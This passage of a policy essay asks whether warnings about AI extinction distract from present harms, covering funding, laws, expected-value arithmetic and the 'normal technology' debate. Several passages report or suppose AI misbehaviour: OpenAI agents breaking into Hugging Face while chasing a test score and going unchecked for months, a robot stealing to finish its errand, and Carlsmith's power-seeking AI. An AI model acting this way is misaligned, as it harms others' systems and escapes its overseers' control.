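Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from what critics have written in the press. In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. A further premise links these effects to neglect of present harms.

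They find little evidence for most of this. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives have influenced policy in many industries, usually by playing dangers down. Companies also react quickly when a present harm embarrasses them. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called some biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline.

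Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's six co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, so critics may want to check the reasoning themselves. Swoboda and colleagues show that interest in present harms held steady or grew while people talked about extinction. They leave an important gap, though, because interest might have grown faster without that talk, since ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything about AI.

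A simpler version of the argument shows more clearly what the critics have to prove:

1. People and institutions have limited attention, money and time.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of these away from near-term harms.
3. The work lost in this way is worth more than whatever the talk of extinction achieves.
4. Therefore people should talk less about extinction.

The first premise is an empirical claim that nobody seriously disputes, but it doesn't establish the second, which needs its own evidence. A minister who spends a day on superintelligence might otherwise have spent it on pensions. A frightening story about AI could even lead a journalist to look into AI generally and then write about hiring software.

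The third premise is only partly empirical. Researchers could measure how much work was lost, but whether that loss outweighs a lower chance of extinction depends on how large the chance is and how much people value each outcome. Someone who thinks the danger is a fantasy will accept the premise at once, while someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% almost certainly won't. The argument has to assume that the danger is small, so it can't show that it is.

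### Do individuals lose interest in present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the second premise directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

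In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

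The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
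|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| How likely they are | 1–10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter | 1–10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only one of the six figures points towards distraction, and it fell just short of statistical significance after an adjustment for the number of hypotheses. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would probably look significant by chance at the usual 5% level even if headlines had no effect. The only clearly significant result in the table, +0.18, suggests that reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. That effect was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test.

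The third experiment was the largest, and judging by its p-value for the last row, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. So a few alarming headlines don't seem to make people care much less about present harms. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The experiments are less informative about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read five headlines and answered straight away. Participants also didn't have to choose between dangers, since they could give every one a nine. Asking them to divide ten dollars between a charity that fights deepfakes and one that studies loss of control would come closer to testing the critics' claim. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes puts the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not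 automatically" at the expense of present problems.

Warnings about extinction may also fail to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Ten months after they wrote this, Coxon's post reached more than 100 million views, but a week of attention doesn't show lasting engagement. Campaigners who fear extinction therefore have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

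### Where the money goes

Philanthropic funding gives the critics better evidence. Loi and colleagues complained in 2025 that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety research, had put $336 million into it. That figure came from a 2023 blog post and is now far too low. The organisation has since changed its name, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports these commitments to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field:

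- $168 million in 2024
- $351 million in 2025
- more than $1 billion expected in 2026, including $352 million in August alone

The largest comparable pledge for near-term concerns is Humanity AI. In October 2025 ten foundations, including the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation, promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, jobs, education, the arts and security. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what one funder of safety research expects to commit in 2026. Humanity AI started slowly, announcing its first grants, worth just over $18 million, in May 2026 (Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* (2026)). By comparison, Manifund (2026) lists a single Coefficient Giving grant of more than $70 million over two years to the safety group Redwood Research.

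The actual gap is smaller than ten to one, because Ford, MacArthur and others also fund such work outside Humanity AI, and some of Coefficient Giving's money pays for security and testing that help with present systems.

An unequal division of funding also doesn't show that one side took money from the other. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who also fund work on global health and farm animals. If they had never heard of AI risk, they would probably have spent much of the money on malaria or better conditions for chickens, rather than on problems with hiring software. Critics might therefore be right that AI risk draws money away from present harms, but those harms would be unrelated to AI.

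Funding for near-term work has meanwhile grown. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its previous large grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. That same month, Ford gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years. In 2021 it had given the institute $1 million over three years. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, and two years later Humanity AI pledged more than twice as much.

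Government spending on the two kinds of work is harder to compare, because budgets seldom separate them. A rough comparison is possible for Britain in 2023, when the government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and its research funding agency gave £31 million to Responsible AI UK, a university programme concerned mostly with AI's effects on society. But Britain also has permanent privacy and discrimination regulators that deal with AI as part of their ordinary work, while the taskforce had little existing work to build on.

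### Did rules on extreme risk replace rules on present harm?

In most places legislators have added rules on extreme risk to rules on present harm.

| | Extreme risk | Present harm |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act: extra duties for the most powerful models, from August 2025 | AI Act: bans on practices such as social scoring, from February 2025; strict rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing, originally due in August 2026 |
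| California | SB 53 (2025): published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Laws on deepfakes (2024) and companion chatbots (2025); rules against discrimination by hiring software (2025) |
| New York | RAISE Act (2025): safety plans and incident reports | Bias audits of hiring software in New York City (2023); safeguards for companion chatbots (2025) |
| United States, federal | No general law | Take It Down Act (2025): a ban on publishing sexual deepfakes without consent |

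California is a useful test because the same governor decided on bills about both present harms and catastrophic risk. In September 2024, Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. The opposite result would have been more likely if talk of extinction had taken over the legislature's agenda. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law on catastrophic risk, and within weeks he signed the law on companion chatbots. He also vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' use of AI to discipline and dismiss workers. He said the bill was too broad, so the veto is weak evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

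The timing of the European Union's AI rules gives the critics more support. The AI Act's duties for powerful models, which negotiators had added to a draft about uses such as hiring and policing, took effect on time. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the strict rules for hiring, credit and policing until as late as December 2027. Protections for job applicants might therefore take effect later than rules meant to guard against rogue models. The Commission's reasons, that technical standards weren't ready and that compliance would burden business, were unrelated to extinction.

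#### From Bletchley to Paris

Summits have fixed timetables, which makes it easier to see when one subject takes time from another. At the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about dangers such as misuse and loss of control. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said they didn't mean to play down bias or misinformation, which they thought other international processes and national governments could handle better. Swoboda and colleagues accept this reasoning, and compare Bletchley to a climate summit that leaves out local air pollution. The reasoning is plausible, but Bletchley led several governments to set up new institutes for testing powerful models, and it produced nothing similar for discrimination.

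When extinction fell down the agenda at the Paris summit of February 2025, most of the attention went to economic growth. Brookings welcomed the change because it wanted policymakers to deal with more urgent harms. If talk of extinction had been the main obstacle, work on present harms should have gained a lot from its absence. It did gain something, as governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a partnership with $400 million for AI in the public interest. But President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration in favour of "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

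When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute days after the Paris summit, it said the new AI Security Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, especially those to security. This is the clearest official example of what the critics fear, because a government told a body of AI experts to leave one kind of harm to others. The institute still works on fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms.

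#### Washington

American federal policy hardly fits the distraction argument. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, required developers of very powerful models to share safety test results with the government. It also told agencies to act on bias, fraud and job losses. Trump cancelled the whole order, ending both kinds of protection, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

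In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing most rules against *disparate impact*, where a practice disadvantages one group even if nobody intended it to. People who claim that hiring software discriminates often rely on this idea, as Mobley does against Workday, because software has no intentions to prove. Private lawsuits can continue, but the applicants have lost the government's help. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in the order he criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. He justified these decisions on grounds of merit and American competitiveness, and later called the extinction danger a hoax, so fear of extinction can't explain them.

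In 2026 federal officials began paying more attention to the most powerful models, for instance when they delayed an OpenAI release. No comparable federal effort deals with hiring software. But the administration had withdrawn much of the protection against discrimination before this began, so the new attention to powerful models doesn't explain the withdrawal.

### Agendas and experts' time

Even if individuals aren't distracted and new laws keep passing, talk of extinction could still affect which questions institutions discuss. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes "decoys" that draw in scholars, journalists and policymakers and create an illusion of accountability. On this view, a hearing about superintelligence does harm if senators leave believing they have held the industry to account even though nobody asked who profits from AI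 or who gave up land and water for it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments couldn't detect this, because a senator may care about data workers as much as before and still never raise the subject.

Loi and colleagues give an example of how such an agenda might form. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who in 2023 became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows that the funder had access. But the four senators held nine forums for their colleagues that year, and only one was mainly about catastrophe. The others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

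Google searches in 2023 are also weak evidence against a broad shift of attention. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis which found that interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or rose after that spring's warnings. Most of the estimates meant to separate the effect of extinction talk from general excitement about AI were too small to distinguish from zero, though extinction talk seemed to reduce interest in copyright somewhat.

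The distraction argument is most likely to be right about experts' time. A graduate student in machine learning who could study either discrimination or loss of control will find far more grants and jobs in the second field because it has more funding. Good researchers are scarcer than money, and the same person can't work full-time in both fields. Nobody seems to have measured how many people have switched, but it wouldn't be hard to ask safety fellowship recipients what they would otherwise have done. If most said they would have worked on making models more capable or gone into finance, research on present harms would have lost few people.

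Coxon's resignation is a good test of news coverage, because it was sudden and had nothing to do with hiring software or deepfakes. Researchers could count articles on those subjects in the weeks before and after it, and compare the change with the change over the same weeks in earlier years. A sharp fall in coverage that lasted into November would support Lennard.

### The reverse complaint

People who fear catastrophe complain that critics use present harms as a reason to put off action on extinction. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, objects that such critics want to set aside the question of extinction or push it into the distant future.

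When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he said it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive. He also cited the burden on the state's companies. The state passed a weaker law a year later. In July 2025, Brookings prioritised risks it considered more urgent, partly because it thought there was "still plenty of time" to solve alignment. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Brookings did support continued research on alignment, but anyone who followed its advice about timing would have been less prepared.

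Companies have used the complaint too. Just before the Bletchley summit, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". Huang similarly wanted to regulate actual rather than theoretical harm, though he also opposed any new AI laws.

The best way to test people who say present harms should come first is to see whether they support doing anything about them. Gebru and Bender pass easily, since they want companies to disclose their data and answer for their products. Newsom passes in part, because he signed the deepfake bills in the same month as his veto. Huang mostly fails, since existing law did not stop the wrongful arrests in Detroit or the images from Grok. The same test can apply to people who put extinction first. When Anthropic's backers or Coefficient Giving say that present harms matter too, critics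 can ask how much they spend on addressing those harms.

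## How can a present harm be weighed against a small chance of catastrophe?

A foundation that takes both biased hospital software and loss of control over AI seriously still has to decide which gets its next million dollars. A common method is to compare *expected value*, which means multiplying the good each grant could do by the probability that it succeeds. But people disagree about which numbers to use, and some doubt that guessed numbers should decide the matter.

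### What goes into the comparison

Extinction would be worse than any present harm because it would kill everyone alive, but present harms are more certain. Police have already arrested people because of face recognition errors, while nobody knows whether AI will ever threaten humanity. A funder most needs to know how much its money would lower the probability of catastrophe. Spending money on a 10% risk that nobody can reduce would achieve nothing, whereas halving a 0.1% risk of killing 8 billion people would save an expected 4 million lives.

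Whether a harm can be reversed matters too. A court can at least partly compensate a wrongly rejected job applicant, but nobody could make up for extinction. Irreversibility also gives people a reason to wait before taking a step they can't undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

Some protections take so long to build that anyone who waits for proof of the danger will start too late. Work on hiring software can show results much sooner. That is a reason to start it now, but it also means less would be lost by starting later.

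An extra million dollars usually achieves the most where people have spent little, because the first grants pay for the best projects. In 2015 this reasoning favoured work on preventing extinction, which hardly anyone funded. The case is less clear now, because one funder expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in a single year. People who fear extinction reply that spending on safety is still tiny compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable.

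The evidence is also much better for some harms than for others. Researchers can count wrongful arrests, while estimates of extinction rest mainly on judgment. Among the podcast guests studied by Koçak and colleagues, two thought it invalid to assign a probability to AI doom. Five others put threats such as climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases ahead of an AI takeover because they found those threats more credible. A funder therefore has to compare AI harms with other threats as well as with each other.

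### A certain 10,000 lives or a slightly smaller chance of extinction

Suppose a government can afford either a health programme or an AI safety programme. Every input here is an assumption:

- The two programmes cost the same.
- The health programme is certain to save 10,000 lives.
- The safety programme slightly lowers the probability that AI kills everyone.
- Extinction would kill 8 billion people.
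- All lives count equally, and only people alive now count.

The safety programme's expected benefit is 8 billion multiplied by the reduction in probability. The programmes have equal expected benefits when that reduction is 10,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 1.25 in a million.

| Assumed reduction in the probability of extinction | Expected lives saved | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | Safety |
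| 1.25 in a million | 10,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | Health |

"Expected" lives saved are an average over possible outcomes. The safety programme will almost certainly save nobody, but there is a very small chance that it saves everybody.

The smaller the danger, the harder it is to break even. If the risk of extinction is 5%, the median in the best-known survey of researchers, the programme has to remove 1/40,000 of that risk. If the risk is 0.01%, it has to remove 1/80, which would be hard for one programme to do.

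The same method applies to a real budget. Assume $5,000 saves a life in a poor country, which is close to what the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates for its best charities. The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 could then save 200,000 people from diseases such as malaria. To save more lives in expectation, the AI safety grants would have to lower the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 40,000.

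### Is a year's delay worth it?

The inputs here are again all assumptions. Suppose AI would soon prevent a tenth of the world's 60 million yearly deaths, and extinction would kill 8 billion people. A one-year delay would then result in 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.925%.

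Someone who expects more from AI can raise the share of deaths it is assumed to prevent. If AI would prevent half of them, the delay has to lower the risk by 0.375 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent all deaths, the delay has to lower the risk by only 0.75 percentage points.

Bostrom's conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) at first seems very different. He also considers only people alive today, but he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if all goes well. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy even with a 97% chance of killing everyone,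 because the chance of survival only has to exceed 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 3%.

But this calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The choice between this year and next year is closer to the 0.75-point case above, because about 0.75% of people die during the wait. An average also doesn't show how the extra years are distributed. Killing 97 people in every 100 and giving the other three 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Bostrom also presents more complicated models that include progress in safety. For many settings of these models, the best strategy is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

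#### When a pause helps

The risk a delay removes may depend on its timing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses during a rapid rise in AI's abilities, and measures danger as *cumulative hazard*, the risk added up over time. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start lowers this total by 0.117, which would raise a 50% chance of survival to about 56%. If companies use their research computers for safety work during the pause, the reduction is 0.255, which would raise the same 50% chance to about 65%.

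Later pauses achieve less, and those that begin after about 16 months make things worse. By then the model already in use is dangerous, so each month of pausing adds to the risk, and there is little future danger left for new safety knowledge to prevent. These figures come from an imagined scenario in which the danger is very high, so they don't measure the real danger. But the example of a year's delay assumes that delay makes people safer, and the scenario shows that it may not.

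A year's delay may also take more restraint than it sounds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a formula for how far slower research postpones a given level of AI. Assume that a laboratory would need two years at full speed, that its computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and that research progress is proportional to the computing power spent on it. If it spends only half as much of its computing power on research, the time *T* it needs follows from

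2.5^*T* = 1 + 2 × (2.5² − 1) = 11.5

so *T* is about 2.7 years. Halving the research effort buys about eight months, not two years, because the slower laboratory does its later work with much more computing power.

### Jones's model of growth against extinction

Both worked examples count only lives, but many people also expect AI to make them much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, put income and survival on the same scale. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considered a society whose AI makes it richer but might kill everyone, and asked how long that society should go on using it. The simplest version of his model assumes:

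- With AI, income grows by 10% a year. Without it, income stays the same.
- Each year of using AI carries a 1% risk of extinction.
- At today's incomes, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year.
- Society can stop using AI whenever it likes and keep the income it has reached.

Another year of AI is worth 10% of a year's consumption. The expected loss from its risk is 1% of the value of a year of life. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at first, so the loss equals 6% of a year's consumption and society should start using AI. As people get richer, staying alive becomes more valuable compared with consuming a little more. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the benefit.

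How soon that happens depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of using AI | Final income, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
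| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

All three rows assume the same AI, so two people who agree about everything AI will do could still disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, just because they value money differently. With γ at 2, wellbeing can rise at most a sixth above its present level, so even infinite wealth would not justify a one-off extinction risk above one in seven.

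The answer also depends on the size of the risk. If AI carries a 2% risk each year, its initial cost is 12% of a year's consumption. That is more than the 10% gain, so society should never use it, whatever γ is. But when Jones assumes that AI reduces deaths as well as raising incomes, people with a γ of 2 or more should accept much larger risks, because they are now weighing lives lost against lives saved.

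The simple model leaves out safety research, so waiting never makes AI safer in it. Tom Houlden added pauses to Jones's framework in a post for effective altruists, also titled *‘The AI Dilemma’*. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had found solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing was the best choice for some settings.

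### Counting people who don't exist yet

Neither worked example counts future generations, so someone who cares only about people alive today can still favour the safety programme or the delay. Including future people makes the case for preventing extinction far stronger. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that what matters most about people's actions today is their effect on the far future.

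If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has over 200,000 years left, according to *Summary*, Thornley's (2022) outline of their paper. At 100 million births a year, somewhat fewer than now, that would mean 20 trillion future people.

| Who counts | Break-even for the safety programme | Break-even for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | 1.25 in a million | 0.075 percentage points |
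| The same people and 20 trillion future ones | 1 in 2 billion | 0.00003 percentage points |

Bostrom used much larger numbers in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", where he calculated that if people could settle the nearby galaxies, each second of delay would mean about 100 trillion fewer potential lives. He still put safety ahead of speed, because the stars will last for billions of years. He thought that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours speed largely because it counts only people now alive. Bostrom states at the start of an online version that he left out the standpoint that also counts potential future people, and that it would matter to an overall judgment.

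David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has challenged the arithmetic behind longtermism. If the risk of extinction is 20% in this century and every later one, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. At 100 million births a year, the extra century would add about 10 billion future lives, rather than 20 trillion. By this calculation, someone who thinks humanity will always be in great danger has less reason to value future people's survival.

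Longtermists usually reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall sharply once people get through it, perhaps with help from safe superintelligence. Thorstad doubts they have good reasons to expect this. His argument doesn't affect the worked examples in their original form, since these concern people already alive.

### Objections

#### Nobody knows the probabilities

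The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are little better than guesses. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can combine physics with records of small asteroids to estimate the risk from large ones. Nobody has comparable records or theory for extinction by AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, which varies enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave almost zero.

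A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. Under one standard scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare disasters for an entire career without it showing in their track record.

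These doubts matter a great deal for the safety programme, because a hundredfold error would turn 80,000 expected lives into 800. They also matter for the delay. If a year's delay removes a tenth of the risk of extinction, it is worthwhile when that risk is above 0.75%. Delay is therefore worthwhile at the AI experts' median estimate but not at the superforecasters'.

Defenders of the calculation reply that a person who is unsure can average over the possibilities. Suppose a funder can't tell whether a programme lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 or by a thousandth of that. If the two are equally likely, the expected benefit is still about 40,000 lives. The programme saves more lives in expectation than the certain 10,000 as long as the higher figure has at least one chance in eight of being right. So the funder can act without knowing the probability to within a factor of a thousand.

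But "means are misleading", as Bates writes in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. As in the surveys of researchers, a few very high estimates can pull the average far above what most people believe, and the decision then depends largely on whether to trust those few. Bates's own best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to such estimates only in public policy and accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find them helpful. A foundation may act on a hunch with its own money, but the two think a government that restricts what people can do owes those people reasons they can examine.

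#### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

In a 2009 dialogue, Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to come back the next day with an astronomical reward. Pascal thinks this is almost impossible, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for letting a tiny chance of a large enough prize outweigh any certain good. Critics think longtermists reason about extinction in the same way.

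The objection has little force if only people alive now count, because at most 8 billion lives are at stake. Reducing the risk by 1 in 10 million would then save an expected 800 lives, fewer than the health programme would save. If 20 trillion future people also count, the same reduction would save an expected 2 million lives, far more than the programme would.

One solution is to ignore all probabilities below some floor, such as 1 in a million. But suppose 1,000 projects each lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 2 million. A government that judged them one at a time would reject them all, although together they would lower the risk by 1 in 2,000 and save an expected 4 million people. A floor is more sensible if it applies to the whole effort. The overall risk would exceed any such floor if it is anywhere near the 1% or 10% that many researchers give.

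#### People with claims now

If an employer's hiring software illegally discriminates against an applicant, the employer owes that applicant a remedy. It can't refuse on the grounds that the money would do more good at a safety institute. Expected value is of little use in judging obligations of this kind, and much of what critics such as Gebru want is for companies to meet the obligations they already have.

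The choice is harder when the money isn't yet owed to anyone. Some philosophers would compare people's claims one by one instead of adding them up. Each person the health programme saves gains a whole life, while the safety programme raises each person on Earth's chance of survival by at most 1 in 100,000. On this view, the health programme should get the money, even though its total expected benefit is lower.

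Governments add up small risks across many people all the time. Cleaner water and safer roads slightly lower everyone's risk, and nobody can name the people they save. If an AI catastrophe came within ten years, most of its victims would be people alive today, who have their own claim to protection.

#### Are the high estimates too high?

Thorstad has also criticised high estimates of extinction risk themselves, in a series of blog posts called "Exaggerating the Risks". One of his targets is a 2021 report by Carlsmith, who broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

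1. By 2070 people can build AI agents that plan and have advanced abilities: 65%.
2. They have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that look attractive: 40%.
4. Some misaligned agents seek power in very harmful ways: 65%.
5. This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

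Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Thorstad thinks Carlsmith gave too little support for instrumental convergence, which the middle of the argument depends on. Small doubts about several steps can greatly lower the final probability. Cutting the probabilities of steps 3, 4 and 5 to a quarter of Carlsmith's figures would give about 0.08%.

Events since 2021 have made steps 1 and 2 much more likely. Treating them as certain and leaving the others unchanged would raise the result to about 10%. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face is also some evidence for step 4, though they were pursuing a test score and did very limited damage. The estimate for step 5 still depends almost entirely on judgment.

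*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about such arguments matter beyond the choice between different AI harms. If the danger of extinction is smaller than longtermists think, poverty, global health and climate change also deserve more attention relative to it.

### The alternative: AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for avoiding the calculation where possible and choosing policies that do some good whether or not the danger is real. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic measures.

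#### Why they expect slow change

They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and adopting those products. Inventions can come quickly, but organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and trained workers differently.

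The harm caused by real-world mistakes also limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their makers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Exam results are a poor guide to how well AI can do real-world work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but that is weak evidence of whether it could practise law.

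This slowness is also part of their case against catastrophe. They argue that an organisation will try an AI system on less important decisions before letting it make important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put a similar machine in charge of a factory.

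Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. They therefore want governments to collect evidence, for instance by requiring companies to report on how people use AI and what goes wrong.

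#### Resilience

Their main recommendation is *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals, schools and power grids could use AI to find weaknesses in their own computer systems before attackers do. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. Governments could protect whistleblowers and set up early warning systems. A hospital with better security is safer from ordinary criminals as well as rogue agents, so nobody needs to estimate the chance of extinction to justify the spending.

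They contrast this with *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by banning open-weight models. They think it relies on a single barrier that will eventually fail, leaving people unprepared. In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare nonproliferation to the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. Courts and later administrations rolled back most of those limits, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

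The approach works less well for open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that releasing them would help if AI is a normal technology but "might make it harder to control a potential superintelligent AI". They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice implies a judgment about how likely superintelligence is, though they don't give a number. Leaving AI unrestricted is also a bet, to which they answer that a state needs better reasons to restrict people's freedom than to leave it alone. This is a serious principle, but it would carry less weight if unrestricted AI could kill everyone.

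#### Does the danger depend on adoption?

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker reason to doubt predictions of catastrophe, because a criminal who uses AI to attack a power grid doesn't have to wait for offices to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of this in their follow-up, but argue that defenders can use the same tools, and that bug-finding software, which is already far better than people at the task, has mostly helped to make computers safer.

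Christiano makes the stronger objection that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year. If he is right, the danger could arrive before most businesses had changed anything. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that has no bearing on whether it is true.

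The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's agents caused the trouble during a test, before anyone had given them an important job, so slow adoption offered no protection. But OpenAI discovered the bad behaviour in a setting where it did limited damage. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI also missed several warnings over about two months, unlike the paper-clip robot's owners, who redesign it as soon as it misbehaves.

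#### What Narayanan and Kapoor say now

The word "normal" has confused some readers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that in an ideal world they would have called their original essay "AI as Technology", and that they should have made it clearer that resilience helps with widespread, gradual harms as well as possible catastrophes.

In his July 2026 talk to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't "losing sleep over it". If Amodei is right that self-improvement has already begun, it could become such a discontinuity.

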